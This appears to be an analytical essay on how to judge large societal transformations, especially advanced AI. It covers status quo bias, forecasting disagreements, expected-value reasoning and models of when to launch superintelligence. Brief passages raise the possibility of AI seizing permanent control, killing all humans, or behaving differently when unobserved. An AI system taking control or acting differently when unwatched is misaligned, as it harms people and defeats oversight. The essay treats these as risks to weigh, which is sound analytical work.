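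Another answer to Kulveit and colleagues is that people can't lose control they never had. Garfinkel points out that nobody decided ten thousand years ago that farming should replace foraging, or that states, slavery and new diseases should follow. In his view, no generation really chooses the future as long as competition is strong or values drift at random. The later gains came without that control, so its absence is not by itself a reason to expect the next transformation to go worse than earlier ones.

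Garfinkel prefers three more precise versions of the worry about AI: even the most powerful people might have unusually little influence over their own lives, future people might be unusually dissatisfied with their world, or humanity might miss a rare chance to cooperate and take control for the first time. He notes that each could happen even if AI systems did what their users wanted. The United States' 1946 proposal for international control of nuclear energy similarly failed because of politics, not engineering.

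One commenter replied that AI might soon take control permanently, in which case people would get only one chance to choose the future. Another thought that human values had changed less over 150,000 years than Garfinkel implied. Garfinkel agreed that biology strongly biases people towards certain values, and that AI systems needn't share this bias.

Nobody planned the societies that followed farming or industry, but the people in them disliked hunger and pain and wanted their children to live, so they kept trying to fix the worst problems, even when it took centuries. If AI systems made most decisions and didn't share these concerns, fewer decisions would be aimed at fixing such problems. This seems to be the most important difference from the past. Garfinkel himself thinks AI could lead to a much worse outcome by our values than farming did by the values of foragers.

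### Disasters that leave no witnesses

A transformation that killed everyone would leave nobody to record it. In *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argue that people will therefore tend to underestimate this kind of danger. Suppose two past transformations each had a chance q of causing human extinction. Whether q was 1% or 90%, anyone looking back will see that humanity survived both times. Philosophers call this an observation selection effect, because the evidence is limited to cases where someone is alive to observe it.

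Teruji Thomas argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that the effect doesn't bias estimates based on the historical record. Survival can be good evidence even for someone who could not have observed the alternative. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner who hears a large firing squad shoot and finds that he is still alive. The prisoner could not have observed his own death, but he has good reason to suspect that the marksmen meant to miss. The same reasoning applies to the two transformations. The chance of surviving both was about 98% if q was 1%, and only 1% if q was 90%. Someone who had thought the two values equally likely should now favour the lower one by 98 to 1.

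Thomas's side of the argument seems right, but it gives the optimist very little support. If q was 10%, the chance of surviving both transformations was 81%, so surviving them is strong evidence against a 90% risk but almost no evidence against a 10% one. A 10% risk of extinction would be enough to change most people's minds about a proposal. The record is also evidence only about the dangers of past transformations. Early farmers couldn't have built a nuclear weapon or engineered a virus, so their survival isn't evidence of how people would handle either.

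### A century of change in a decade

People can correct a harmful change only if they have time to notice it and respond. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill considers what would happen if AI produced a century's worth of new technology in ten years while human institutions stayed as slow as they are now. He illustrates this by imagining the century after 1925 compressed into ten years. About three months would pass between the start of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and the destruction of Hiroshima. The Cuban Missile Crisis would last a little over a day instead of 13. Robert Kennedy, who advised his brother the president during the crisis, believed they would probably have made much riskier decisions with only 24 hours.

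If technology advanced ten times faster, a parliament elected every five years would have to cope with what is now fifty years of new technology between elections. Some of the evidence that voters and politicians need would still take just as long to gather. MacAskill notes that an ideal trial of how diet affects lifespan would take about 70 years, however clever the researchers were. New foods, drugs and pastimes could therefore arrive ten times faster without proof of their long-term harms arriving any sooner.

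AI might also help people correct mistakes faster. But MacAskill expects governments to adopt AI advice more slowly than companies, because of privacy rules, procurement and doubts about whether handing over political decisions is legitimate. That would leave regulators further behind the firms they regulate. Faster change could still have the advantage of shortening the harmful period. *If AI is normal technology* suggests that farming made life worse for about ten thousand years and industry for closer to a hundred, so AI's harmful period might be much shorter. However, two cases are too few to establish a trend, and a shorter harmful period would be no better if people didn't survive it.

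MacAskill thinks economic growth of about 10% a year might be ideal. At that rate an economy doubles roughly every seven years, as China's did at its fastest. China is some evidence that a society can absorb this much change and mostly benefit. No country has shown that people can cope with decades of growth at 50% or 100% a year. MacAskill considers growth that fast possible after an intelligence explosion, a very rapid increase in AI's abilities driven by AI's own research.

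Researchers are already looking for signs of such an acceleration. The evaluator METR examined one leading AI company in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

Revenue growth has sped up, but this is hard to interpret. The writer Benjamin Todd calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (2026) that the revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so overall growth would have risen as Anthropic became a larger part of the total, even if neither company had sped up.

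Better AI models also don't immediately change how hospitals, farms or courts work. But a forecaster now needs a reason to assume that society will have as long to adjust to AI as it had to adjust to steam power.

### What forecasters disagree about

In 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute published a study in which it tried to settle the disagreement about AI through discussion. Eleven sceptics and eleven concerned participants spent eight weeks reading, arguing and making forecasts. The sceptics were mostly superforecasters, who have unusually good records at predicting events over a few months or years. The concerned participants were specialists, whom the institute found partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, the study's funder.

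A sceptical group and a concerned group estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation would not recover for at least a million years. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%, still more than 160 times as high. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding didn't explain the gap. They also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and might narrow the gap, but one of the best would be expected to close only about 5% of it.

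The groups started from different reference classes. The sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants started from the fate of less intelligent species after humans appeared, and were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps.

The sceptics and the concerned group disagreed much less about a longer period and a wider range of harms. The sceptics gave a median chance of 30%, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low wellbeing within the next thousand years. Quoting only the 0.12% would suggest that the sceptics expected AI to turn out well, even though they saw a substantial chance of terrible results in the long run.

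MacAskill used to assume that change would be slow, as he thinks superforecasters typically do. He doubted that the present was an unusually important time, because technological progress had been steady for a century. He then noticed that people who reasoned about underlying causes had made better predictions about the coronavirus, solar power and AI than people who assumed that broad trends would continue. He admits that he tracked this only informally.

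MacAskill's observation is about how fast things change, and fast change can be good or bad. A forecast of catastrophe by 2100 combines at least two judgements, the chance that AI transforms the world by then and the chance that such a transformation ends in catastrophe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sceptic put the first at 10% and the second at 1.2%, for an overall risk of 0.12%. If recent progress persuades the sceptic to raise the first to 90%, the overall risk rises ninefold to about 1.1%, still far below 20%. To reach 20%, the sceptic would also have to raise the second figure to about 22%, and the speed of progress alone gives no reason to do that. Evidence about whether AI systems behave well when nobody is checking them, or about what happens to the people they replace, would be much more relevant to the second figure.

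## Checking the judge for bias for or against change

People who agree on all the evidence can still disagree about a transformation because they have different attitudes to change itself. Status quo bias is a preference for the present state just because it is the present state, and it makes any large change look worse than it is. Other biases make change look better than it is, so a judge has to check for both.

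*The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes a survey of two groups of electricity customers in California, one with much more reliable service than the other. Customers chose among six combinations of reliability and price, including their current one. In the group with reliable service, 60.2% chose to keep it, and only 5.7% preferred the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. In the group with unreliable service, 58.3% chose to keep it, and only 5.8% preferred the other group's more reliable service. Some customers may have had good reasons, such as already owning a generator, but it's hard to believe that so many in both groups happened to have the service that suited them best.

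### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord propose a test for status quo bias. If someone thinks that both raising and lowering a quantity would be bad, they need to explain why its present value is better than the values on either side. If they can't, status quo bias is a likely explanation for their view.

Their main example is a safe treatment that would make people more intelligent. Critics worry that cleverer people would get bored more easily or invent worse weapons. But hardly any of them want people to become less intelligent, so they seem to believe that human intelligence is already at its best level. Similarly, the US president's bioethics council listed problems with much longer lives and added that it wouldn't want shorter ones either, but it never explained why the present lifespan should be the right one. The philosopher Michael Sandel may pass the test, because he opposes giving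 parents more control over their children's traits and seems to think they already have too much.

Suppose a government wants to use new machines to cut the working week from 40 hours to 36, and a critic objects that people would lose their sense of purpose. The critic also opposes a 44-hour week. If a week gets worse at the same rate on both sides of the best length, the critic can be right about both changes only if the best length is between 38 and 42 hours. If the best length were equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 80 hours, it would have a 4/80, or 5%, chance of falling in that range. The critic therefore needs a specific reason to think the best length is close to 40 hours.

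The test gives a less definite answer when the proposed change is very large, as Bostrom and Ord accept. If the machines would cut the week to 10 hours, the opposite change is a 70-hour week. Both are worse than 40 hours if the best length is between 25 and 55 hours, which has a 30/80, or 37.5%, chance of being true.

The test also works badly for a change that affects many things at once. In Fisher's model with 100 features, a random step half as long as the distance to the optimum helps only about 0.6% of the time. A step in the opposite direction has the same chance, so about 99% of the time both make things worse. Someone who opposes both a transformation and its opposite may therefore be unbiased. The test makes more sense when applied to one quantity at a time, such as working hours or lifespan. Steve Clarke (2016) also argues that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than Bostrom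 and Ord thought, and that they overlooked a way for defenders of the status quo to answer it.

Bostrom and Ord add a double reversal test. Suppose a poison in the water supply is about to lower everyone's intelligence from 100 to 90 on some scale. Doctors have a safe treatment that permanently adds 10 points, and nearly everyone agrees to use it to stay at 100. Years later the poison is about to disappear, which will raise people to 110. Hardly anyone would add more poison to keep them at 100. If it's better to let people reach 110, then the treatment would have been worth having even without the poison.

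This story separates two possible meanings of the status quo: the present level of intelligence, and whatever happens if nobody intervenes. One weakness is that people may refuse to add poison because poisoning is wrong, whatever level of intelligence is best. A fairer version would make the treatment a daily pill. People could then return to 100 by stopping, but most would probably keep taking it.

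The double reversal test doesn't always favour change. If everyone grew four inches taller, they would need new clothes, vehicles and doorways, and would gain very little. People who had taken growth hormone to offset some cause of shrinking could sensibly stop once that cause disappeared.

### Good reasons to prefer the present

Someone who sees no gain from change in either direction may have a good explanation. One is that selection has already found a good value. Human hearts are about the right size because people with badly sized hearts were less likely to survive. Bostrom and Sandberg use the same reasoning when they ask why humans haven't already evolved an improvement, and it applies only where selection favoured what people want. Joel Janhonen suggests in *Wisdom of the Established Pattern* that the dislike of change may contain some inherited wisdom. That is plausible for the kinds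 of change our ancestors often faced, but they never faced a change to the whole world at once.

Another good reason is the cost of switching. The metric system is probably better than American units, but the United States might lose more by switching than it would gain. Bostrom and Ord point out that the disruption happens only once, while the benefits last. In a transformation, though, the disruption can last a person's whole lifetime, as it did for the British weavers whose trade disappeared.

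Risk can also justify keeping things as they are, but uncertainty alone can't, because a change might turn out better than anyone expected. Bostrom and Ord imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, debating whether to become as intelligent as modern people. The tribe couldn't have foreseen literature or music. Uncertainty favours the present only if the possible losses are larger than the possible gains when both are weighted by their probabilities. That is a serious possibility for any change that might cause extinction, but much less likely for a four-hour cut in the working week.

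Someone who counts only the interests of people alive today may object that a radical change would replace them with different people instead of making them better off. Bostrom and Ord reply that children change enormously as they grow up, and nobody thinks this is bad for them. But children grow up among adults who can explain what adulthood is like, and the first people to go through a radical change would have nobody to explain what life is like afterward.

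### Valuing what already exists

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen thought that people are right to give existing things some extra weight, and that there is a reason to keep a valuable thing even if something slightly better could replace it. Ralf Bader (2013), reviewing Cohen's *Finding Oneself in the Other*, describes three grounds for this view. People have personal ties to particular things. A valuable thing matters as the particular thing it is, not only for the amount of value it contains. People should accept some of what they find in the world instead of treating all of it as material to reshape.

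Jacob Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, illustrates this with the Bible's story of Job, who loses his children and his animals and is later given ten more children and twice as many animals. The new children can't make up for the dead ones, even if the new animals make up for those he lost. If ways of life are at all like children in this respect, someone could oppose both higher and lower intelligence without making a mistake, because either change would damage something valuable that already exists. Nebel calls this only a partial defence, since the benefits of a change could still outweigh the loss.

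His argument doesn't give us a reason to preserve everything that exists. He imagines a genie who could switch Britain to driving on the right without accidents or expense. Many people would see no reason to prefer the left just because Britons already drive there. The argument also gives no reason to preserve an injustice.

Bader finds a problem with treating the extra weight as additional value. Suppose an old forest is worth 10, plus 3 because it already exists, and a park that could replace it would be worth 12. Before the change, people should keep the forest, because 13 is more than 12. But if someone builds the park anyway, it also gains 3 for existing and is worth 15. People would then have been right to oppose the change, yet should be glad of it afterwards.

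*Against Conservatism About Value* raises the more basic objection that Cohen's principle simply turns status quo bias into a theory. This doesn't refute the principle, since the dispute is about whether preferring the status quo is a mistake. But it does mean that Cohen's defenders need a further reason for the preference. Travis Quigley offers one in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment* (2024). People become attached to the things in their lives, and losing those things hurts. Someone always ready to swap a spouse for a slightly better one would probably have a worse life than someone who was content. Quigley's account also explains why people want to restore things they have recently lost, and why this wish fades.

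If attachment is the reason to keep old things, it mostly supports the claims of people who are alive when a change happens. Their grandchildren will be attached to whatever replaced those things. O'Brien's *Conservatism Reconsidered* tries to describe a case without attachment. In one history, a valuable thing has always existed until someone destroys it. In the other, the thing comes into existence at that moment and lasts forever. It exists for equally long in both, so anyone who still prefers the second history seems to care about preservation for its own sake. Quigley doubts that many people feel strongly about such an abstract case.

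When judging a transformation, the size of the extra weight given to existing things matters more than its source. If existing things deserved 30% more weight than their replacements, that would justify rejecting a future 20% better than the present, but not one three times as good.

### What people imagine when they imagine change

People can misjudge change in ways other than status quo bias. Adam Mastroianni and Ethan Ludwin-Peery (2022), in *Things could be better*, found that when people think about how something could be different, they mostly think of improvements. They asked 91 people what they often thought about or used, and compiled a list of 52 items such as "your phone", "people" and "the economy". Another 243 people each described how six of these items could be different, then rated each imagined change from −3 (much worse) to 3 (much better). The average rating was above zero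 for all 52 items, and about 90% of the participants imagined improvements on average. Even pets, which people rated more highly than anything else on the list, could be healthier, able to talk or immortal.

In a separate survey, a slight majority of people interpreted "different" as a polite way of asking for improvements. To check whether this affected the ratings, Mastroianni and Ludwin-Peery asked another 158 people how things could be "better or worse" or "worse or better", and got almost identical ratings. They found the same pattern among 95 people in Poland and 307 people in China who answered in Mandarin. The result is therefore unlikely to be peculiar to Americans, although the same two researchers ran all of these studies.

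Ease doesn't explain why improvements came to mind first. When the researchers paid people to list as many changes as they could, those asked for improvements averaged 5, while those asked for ways things could be worse averaged 5.5. Scientific American's *Why We Imagine* suggests an explanation. People mostly imagine alternatives after failing at something, such as sleeping through an exam, and thinking of a better one may help them next time.

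Someone who judges a transformation by listing the ways society could be different will probably list far too many improvements. This bias affects which possibilities people consider more than how likely they think those possibilities are. When the participants estimated how likely their imagined improvements were, the most common answer was 0%. A planning team could partly correct for the bias by having some members list only ways a proposal could make things worse.

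The experiments were mostly about familiar things, and people may react differently to a detailed picture of a strange society. Hanson has talked to audiences about the future for four decades. In his experience, most people are vaguely optimistic until someone describes a distant future in plausible detail, and then they become very uncomfortable.

### Why the past seems kinder

People also tend to think that society has been getting worse. In *The illusion of moral decline*, Mastroianni and Daniel Gilbert (2023) collected 177 questions about whether morality was changing, which pollsters had asked more than 220,000 Americans between 1949 and 2019. On 84% of the questions, most people said it had declined. In 59 other countries, most people reported decline on 86% of 58 questions. Americans were about as likely to report a decline in 1949 as in 2019.

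To test whether morality had declined, Mastroianni and Gilbert looked at 107 questions about the present, such as whether people had been treated with respect the day before or had let a stranger go ahead of them in a queue. Pollsters had repeated each question over at least ten years, and about 4.5 million Americans had answered. On average, the year of the survey explained less than 0.3% of the variation in the answers. Laboratory experiments on cooperation offer a more direct measure. In the Harvard Gazette article *Moral breakdown is a fake problem* (2023), Mastroianni said that a review of 511 such experiments over more than fifty years had found a 10% rise in cooperation.

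Mastroianni and Gilbert suggest that two known biases together produce the illusion. People pay more attention to bad news about strangers than to good news, so the present looks bad. They also forget bad events faster than good ones, or stop minding them, so the past looks good. If this is right, people should see less decline among people they know well, and less decline before they were born, because they have no memories of that time to distort.

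Both predictions held. In one study, people thought that the individuals they knew personally had become kinder and more honest since 2005, while people in general had become less so. In another, 387 Americans rated how "kind, honest, nice, and good" people were at different times, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 4.27 for the present, 4.96 for when the participant was 20, and 5.13 for the year the participant was born. It was 5.14 for 20 years before the participant's birth and 5.05 for 40 years before. People of every age seemed to think that the decline had begun around when they were born. Clearer Thinking's *Report #10* (2024) repeated this study with 533 people and confirmed all four of its main findings.

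*Who Denigrates Today's Youth?* found that people who have a good trait, such as being well read, tend to assume that children of their own generation had it too, so today's children seem worse by comparison. Narcissistic people, who seem to remember the children of the past as narcissistic, were less inclined to think that children had become more narcissistic.

The successful replication confirms that people perceive a moral decline, but not that their perception is wrong. *The illusion of the illusion of moral decline* (2023) objects that people could keep giving the same answers about their contemporaries while morality got worse, because their standards might have fallen too. Mastroianni and Gilbert reply that most of their questions were about specific acts, such as assault, whose meaning has hardly changed.

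The blogger Scott Alexander makes more detailed criticisms in *Is There An Illusion Of Moral Decline?* Most of the repeated questions cover only about 2000 to 2015. The one going back to the 1960s asks whether people are afraid to walk alone near their homes at night. The share who said yes hardly changed, at 34% and 37%, although the violent crime rate rose to about two and a half times its earlier level. Many people had moved to safer suburbs in the meantime.

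Alexander also suspects that the statistics hide real changes, and a simple calculation supports him. The share of Americans who said that most people can be trusted fell from about 45% to 30% over roughly fifty years. If it fell steadily, the variance due to the year is 0.15²/12 ≈ 0.0019, while the total variance of the yes-or-no answers is about 0.375 × 0.625 ≈ 0.234. The year therefore accounts for about 0.8% of the variance, which matches the figure that Mastroianni and Gilbert list for this question. By this measure, the change looks negligible, even though the share of trusting people fell by a third. Even a figure of 0.3% could correspond to a shift of about nine percentage points.

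The claim that everyday morality has stayed the same is therefore much weaker than the claim that people always think it is declining. But the second claim is enough to show that a general feeling of decline is poor evidence about any particular change, since people born in 1950 and people born in 1990 can't both be right that the decline started when they were born.

### Judging with values that the change has made

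Alexander also suggests that people see decline because they judge later decades by the standards they learned as children. An American born in 1940 might have learned that good people go to church and wait until marriage to have sex. Between 1940 and 2020, church membership fell from 75% to 50%, and the share of people who had sex before marriage rose from 20% to 75%. By the standards of 1940 this was a real decline, but none of the questions Alexander found in the study's measures of present morality dealt with sex, religion, patriotism or hard work.

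This can't fully explain the experiments, because participants rated how kind and honest people were, not how often they went to church. But it describes a problem for anyone who judges a transformation. Suppose a society's norms move one step every sixty years, and people give 10 points to a society with the norms they grew up with and take off 2 points for each step away from them.

| Where the judge grew up | Rating of 1900 | Rating of 1960 | Rating of 2020 | Rating of 2080 |
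|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| 1960 | 8 | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| 2020 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 8 |
| 2080 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |

The judge from 1900 sees only decline, the judge from 2080 sees only progress, and the judge from 2020 sees progress until 2020 and loss after it. Someone could therefore find both optimism about history and pessimism about the future convincing just because of when they were born.

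Mastroianni and Gilbert begin their paper with the Roman historian Livy, who complained about moral decline more than 2,000 years ago. They take this as a sign that people have always had the same illusion. Alexander replies that Livy might have been right by his own standards. Earlier Romans had let a husband kill his wife if he caught her drinking, and one thing Livy regretted was that people were no longer willing to tolerate such things. Livy and modern Americans would consider each other morally insane.

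A judge can reduce this problem by using measures that people before and after a change would both accept. Parents in 1800 and parents today would both call the fall in child deaths an improvement. They might disagree about the decline of religion, so a judge whose verdict depends on that decline should state the standard used.

With this method, the judge must be careful about whose earlier standards to use. Many slave owners thought that abolition made the world worse, but the people they enslaved did not need modern values to see it as an improvement. When people living before a change disagreed about it, the judge should give particular attention to those who were worst off.

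### Fear of AI and fear of the future

Hanson thinks that fear of AI is mostly fear of the future. Human cultures have changed enormously over the last 100,000 years, and he expects technological and economic change to become more than fifty times faster within the next century or so. If culture keeps pace, people's descendants will soon have very different values, even without AI. Some of them might live alongside today's people and have much more power. Hanson argues that people fear much the same thing from AI but rarely worry about it from human descendants.

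He also thinks that most people would have voted against most past changes if they had understood what was coming. His example is nuclear energy, which the public pictured unusually vividly about fifty years ago and largely rejected. He concludes that if change has been good overall, that is partly because people couldn't foresee it.

We can apply Hanson's point by imagining human descendants with the same values and behaviour in place of the AI. If someone objects to machines that enjoy unfamiliar music and live in unfamiliar families, but wouldn't mind great-grandchildren who did the same, the objection is about who the successors are. But if the successors would kill everyone, that would be no more acceptable if they were human.

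Commenters gave Hanson much the same answer. One pointed out that he had hardly mentioned people's fear that AI might kill all humans, which is the largest difference between the two cases. Another welcomed new technology in general but compared advanced AI to an invasion by more intelligent aliens. Hanson added a note to his essay, in which he argues that anyone who trusts human descendants much more than AI has to believe that those descendants are far less likely than AI to kill earlier generations, even if culture changes much faster. He asks how sure people are of that.

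Garfinkel accepts that biology biases humans towards certain values, and human descendants would probably inherit that bias, which is some reason to trust them more. Extinction would also be a disaster by the standards of foragers, Romans and nearly everyone alive today, so fearing it doesn't depend on attachment to the customs of one period.

People who would have rejected a past change were not necessarily wrong. A forager who voted against farming might have spared many generations of descendants from worse health and harsher rulers, but might also have prevented the vaccines and abundant food that came thousands of years later.

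## From the odds to a decision, with two worked cases

Suppose a proposed change has a 90% chance of making the world 1 point worse than the present and a 10% chance of making it 5 points better. Its expected value is 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 5 = −0.4, so people who go by expected value should turn it down. Suppose instead that they could undo a bad result, and that trying the change and going back would leave the world only 0.2 points worse than the present. The expected value becomes 0.9 × (−0.2) + 0.1 × 5 = +0.32, and they should try it, even though it is still nine times as likely to fail as to succeed.

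The change is worth trying as long as people lose less than about 0.56 points by going back. If they lose only 0.2 points when they manage to undo the change but the full 1 point when they fail, they need to succeed at least 56% of the time. For example, a city can reopen a street to cars within a day, but it can't bring back a medieval quarter it has demolished.

### What waiting is worth

If people can't undo a change, they may still be able to study it first. A perfect study would let them accept the change if it was good and refuse it if it was bad, which is worth 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 points, minus whatever they lose by waiting. Waiting is better than refusing outright if they lose less than 0.5 points by waiting. If the change is reversible, trying it at once is already worth 0.32 points, so waiting is better only if they lose less than 0.18 points.

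Real studies are sometimes wrong. One that gives a favorable result for 90% of good changes and 20% of bad ones is worth 0.1 × 0.9 × 5 − 0.9 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.27 points. If 60% of bad changes get a favorable result, the sum is 0.45 − 0.54 = −0.09, so people should refuse the change whatever the result, and the study is worth nothing.

The worst case can matter more than any of this. Suppose 1 percentage point of the 90% is an irreversible disaster of −100. Even if every other bad result can be reversed at a loss of only 0.2, the expected value falls from +0.32 to −0.68. A 0.32% chance of such a disaster is enough to cancel the whole benefit of the trial, and for a disaster of −1,000, a chance of about 0.03% is enough. Nobody can reliably tell a 0.03% chance from a 0.3% chance for a change that has never happened before.

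### When the expected value may not exist

These sums assume that the future has an expected value. Wilkinson (2022), in *The unexpected value of the future*, argues that it may not have one, at least for someone who counts all lives equally whenever they are lived and adds up their value. He starts from a gamble called the Pasadena game. Someone tosses a coin until it first lands heads. If this happens on the first toss, the player gains 2, on the second the player loses 2, on the third the player gains 8/3, on the fourth the player loses 4, and so on, with larger and larger amounts. Multiplying each amount by its probability gives:

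1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …

The total approaches 0.69 when we add the terms in this order. If we instead add one gain, then two losses, and repeat that pattern, the total of the same terms approaches 0.35. Other orders can give any total we like. Nothing in the game determines the order, so no total is the right one.

If there is any chance that someone will one day play this game for real stakes, the expected value of the whole future is also undefined. Wilkinson accepts that people might reasonably say they know this will never happen. In his more serious argument, he models the future beyond all our specific predictions as separate settlements that reproduce. He argues that our evidence about such a future supports a probability distribution whose expected value is also undefined.

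The Agnesi game, another of Wilkinson's examples, makes the defect easier to see. It can give any gain or loss, and a result ten times as large is about a tenth as likely. Gains between 10 and 100 therefore add about 0.73 to the average, as do gains between 100 and 1,000, and so on without end. Losses subtract the same amounts, so the expected value is infinity minus infinity.

One way to avoid this problem is to limit how much very large outcomes count. If we count every gain above 1,000 as 1,000 and every loss beyond 1,000 as −1,000, the Agnesi game is worth 0. If we keep the limit on gains but raise the limit on losses to 100,000, it is worth about −1.5. The answer depends on the limits, and there's no obvious way to choose them. Wilkinson shows that some attitudes to risk would also avoid the problem, and he proposes an extension of expected value theory that can compare such gambles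 without assuming any aversion to risk.

The problem is much less serious for someone judging how a change will affect people alive now and their grandchildren, because a few billion lives can gain or lose only so much. It is serious for anyone whose case depends on trillions of lives in the far future. They should at least check whether their conclusion holds when the most extreme outcomes are given less weight.

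### Not knowing whether the future is good

*Axiological Cluelessness* (2025) raises a different difficulty, which is that people may have no idea whether the far future will be good or bad. It borrows the philosopher Karl Popper's argument that nobody can predict the course of history, because history depends heavily on what people discover, and nobody can predict a discovery in detail without already having made it. Forecasting records also support this. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that the accuracy of experts' political and economic predictions fell close to chance about five years ahead.

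The strong form of the paper's claim is that people are completely ignorant about the value of the future thousands of years from now. If so, they should treat good and bad futures as equally likely, which makes the far future's expected value zero. Preventing human extinction would still save the people who would have died in it, but the generations that might follow would add nothing to its expected value. The weak form is only that people know so little about the far future that they should account for their ignorance when making decisions.

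The strong form relies on the principle of indifference, whose answers depend on how people divide up the possibilities. Equal chances of good and bad also don't guarantee an average of zero. A 50% chance of +3 and a 50% chance of −1 average +1, so the paper also has to assume that good futures are as good as bad futures are bad. Even that may not be enough, because the Agnesi game has balanced gains and losses but no expected value.

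People also have some relevant evidence, since MacAskill points out that hardly anyone pursues bad things for their own sake. That is a reason to lean slightly towards good futures while people like us are in charge. The weak form still seems right, though. A forecast that a transformation will be good for fifty years should count for much more than one that it will be good for fifty thousand.

### Small steps or open options

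Popper thought that if nobody can foresee where history is going, people should fix the most urgent problems one at a time instead of designing an ideal society. He called this piecemeal engineering. The payoff example supports this policy when going back subtracts 0.2 from the payoff. The policy assumes that people can divide a change into small parts, see what each part does, and reverse the failures.

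In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill agrees that grand designs have a bad record, since most past utopias look dreadful to later generations. But he thinks solving problems one by one won't be enough as superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans at everything) arrives. Many huge problems would come at once, and people would need a way to decide which matter most. For example, they might have to choose between speeding up AI to cure diseases and slowing it down to improve security.

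MacAskill proposes aiming instead for viatopia, his term for a state of society that is on track for a near-best future even if nobody yet knows what that future looks like. He compares this approach to people lost in the wilderness climbing to higher ground before they choose a direction. A society in this state would be rich, peaceful and very unlikely to suffer a catastrophe, and its people could debate what they value and change course.

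This policy assumes that some things are useful whatever goals people later choose, and that people who have those things will choose well. The first assumption is fairly safe for peace and scientific knowledge. The second is much less certain, because a society with many options also has many bad ones. MacAskill wants to keep many different futures possible, but he also wants the arrangements that protect this choice to be hard to overturn. A constitution that nobody can change, for example, protects people from a future tyrant but also preserves any mistakes in it.

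### Delay, and the case against it

Delay is worthwhile only if people learn from it and act on what they learn. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, models this with safety tests that an AI system fails with a probability equal to its risk of causing catastrophe. A system with an 80% risk has less than a 1% chance of passing three such tests. One with a 20% risk passes all three about half the time, and one with a 10% risk about 73% of the time. Tests like these would catch an extremely dangerous system but could easily miss a less dangerous one. Bostrom concludes that people should decide which results would make them go ahead and which would make them wait, rather than fix a launch date in advance.

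The people who decide also have to see the results. When METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it could have helped other developers. If this became the norm, outsiders could wait a long time and still learn little.

Waiting can also lead to more deaths. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths by curing diseases and ageing. He compares launching it to risky surgery for someone with a fatal illness. Suppose people alive today have 40 years left on average, and success would extend this to 1,400 years, the life expectancy of someone who kept a healthy 20-year-old's chance of dying. Launching superintelligence immediately is then better for them than never launching it if (1 − risk) × 1,400 is more than 40, which holds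 for any extinction risk below about 97%. If success would give them only 60 years, the limit falls to 33%.

The choice is usually between now and later rather than now and never. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate without superintelligence (1/40), m₁ the rate with it (1/1,400), and r the rate at which safety research reduces the risk. Each extra year of waiting reduces the risk, but also means that about one person in 40 dies before the launch. In Bostrom's model, expected lifespan is greatest if the launch happens when the risk has fallen to:

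(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

If the risk starts at p₀, this takes (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)] years. When the bracketed expression is 1 or less, launching at once is optimal in the model. The table shows the results for four starting risks.

| Risk at the start | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | launch now | launch now | wait 7 months |
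| 20% | launch now | wait 8 months | wait 2.6 years |
| 50% | launch now | wait 9 years | wait 4 years |
| 80% | wait 14 years | wait 14 years | wait 5 years |

The model can give strange results, as the left-hand column shows. When safety improves by only 1% a year, the best choice in the model is to launch at any risk below about 69%, because most people alive today would be dead before the risk fell much further.

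This follows from counting only people who already exist. Suppose we also count 800 billion future people, each of whom would live for 80 years unless AI caused extinction first. The highest risk worth taking in the choice between now and never then falls from 97% to about 14%. With 8 trillion future people, it falls below 2%. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), which looks at the choice from humanity's standpoint, found that taking a risk of a few percent could be rational but called any such figure very speculative.

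In a note on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he had also planned to analyse the choice from the standpoint of preventing existential risk, but left that out because the paper was already long. He also says that his models don't by themselves support any particular policy.

People who share Bostrom's standpoint can still disagree with him about the risk. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the case for faster AI development abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58 and fears that AI will kill him before he turns 65. If he thinks the risk is 80% and that research could reduce it by 10% a year, then by Bostrom's formula he should support a delay of 14 years.

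Bostrom advises developing the technology quickly and then perhaps pausing for a few months or years before using it widely. He expects safety research to go fastest at that point, because researchers would have the real system to study. He lists many ways a pause could backfire. It could move the work to secretive military projects or less careful countries, or become permanent. And if computers kept improving during the pause, AI might advance dangerously fast afterwards. He accepts that a much longer delay could make sense if people expected to conquer ageing without superintelligence, since far fewer people would then die waiting.

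### A proposal for staged limits

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed a way to combine small steps with delay. In *People must remain in control of the future*, the company's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the limits would loosen as safety methods improved, and that a lab would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman suggest measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. They don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs obeyed it, or what would happen to a lab that didn't. Stephen Downes (2026), a Canadian writer on education and technology, commented that this amounted to having no limits.

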